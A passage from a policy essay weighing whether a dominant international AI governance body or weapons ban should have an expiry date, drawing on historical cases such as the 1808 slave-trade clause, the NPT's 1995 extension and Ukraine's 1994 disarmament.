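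A real expiry date would make it almost impossible for an institution to last a million years. If the weapons ban expired unless renewed by a vote every 20 years, it would face 50,000 votes in that time. Even if each vote had a 99.9% chance of passing, the ban would almost certainly fail long before the end. Founders who want near-certain permanence would therefore have to make the vote a formality rather than a real decision.

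Past expiry dates have had mixed results. The United States Constitution of 1787 barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and barred any amendment to that clause until then. The protection ended on time, and Congress banned the trade from the first day it could. But the enslaved population grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860, and slavery ended only after a civil war. The Intelsat partners also kept to their interim terms and later reduced the American vote. By contrast, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. That was a good decision for anyone who supports the treaty, but it shows that a temporary agreement can become permanent at its first renewal.

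In the cases where expiry dates worked, people outside the arrangement still had the power to end it when the time came. A dominant institution would have no such outsiders. If it had also chosen what its citizens and AI systems believed, they would vote to renew it every time. An expiry date would help only if the founders also protected the voters' independence, for example by forbidding the institution to shape their values and by leaving some AI systems outside its control.

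AI could help enforce the expiry date. If developers can make AI systems keep to a purpose for a million years, they can presumably also make them stop serving an institution after 20 years unless a valid vote renews it. Without that vote, the body's AI inspectors would refuse orders from the day after its term ended. This would be a much stronger guarantee than a treaty clause, but it relies on the same alignment methods as permanent rule, and the body's leaders would have 20 years to replace the inspectors.

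The founders would also have to decide what happens if the members miss the deadline for agreeing on permanent arrangements. MacAskill's draft sets the deadline at five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first, but includes no fallback. If the temporary rules continued, the United States would keep its majority and so have a reason to delay. If the project dissolved, half of the data centres would still be on American soil. An automatic reduction in the American vote would put more pressure on the United States to negotiate, but would also make it less likely to sign the treaty.

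The final years of a weapons ban would be dangerous in another way. If states expect the ban to lapse, each has reason to prepare in secret to rearm first. In the earlier example of a pact between AI rivals, the threat of punishment deterred cheating only while more than seven and a half years remained. With the same numbers, it would deter cheating for only the first twelve and a half years of a 20-year ban. Governments could reduce this problem by voting on renewal long before the ban was due to end.

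### Whether rivals would prefer a temporary body

A longer future gives a declining power more to lose, so a short term should make agreement easier. Forethought cites Intelsat as evidence, arguing that its temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join. But an unfavourable deal on satellites would not have left those countries defenceless.

A short term reassures a country only if the country can recover what it gave up once the term ends, as it could after a pause in AI training. But a dominant body would not let a disarmed state rebuild its nuclear weapons. For that state, a 20-year term is hardly different from a permanent one, and the value of a promise to renegotiate depends entirely on its rivals' goodwill at the time.

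The weaker side may even prefer a permanent body. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in return for assurances that Russia, the United States and Britain would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea 20 years later. A country in Ukraine's position would want protection that did not expire, but one that expected to grow stronger would want the chance to renegotiate. Before AGI, neither the United States nor China can be sure which position it will be in.

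Talking openly about extensions could make even a short agreement harder to reach. A reader of MacAskill's essay warned that people who want faster AI development may see a one-month pause as the start of an indefinite one, especially if its supporters say they hope to prolong it. Hiding that hope would be dishonest and would destroy trust if it came out. Governments could instead require every member's consent for each extension, which would reassure the doubters but let any one member end the pause.
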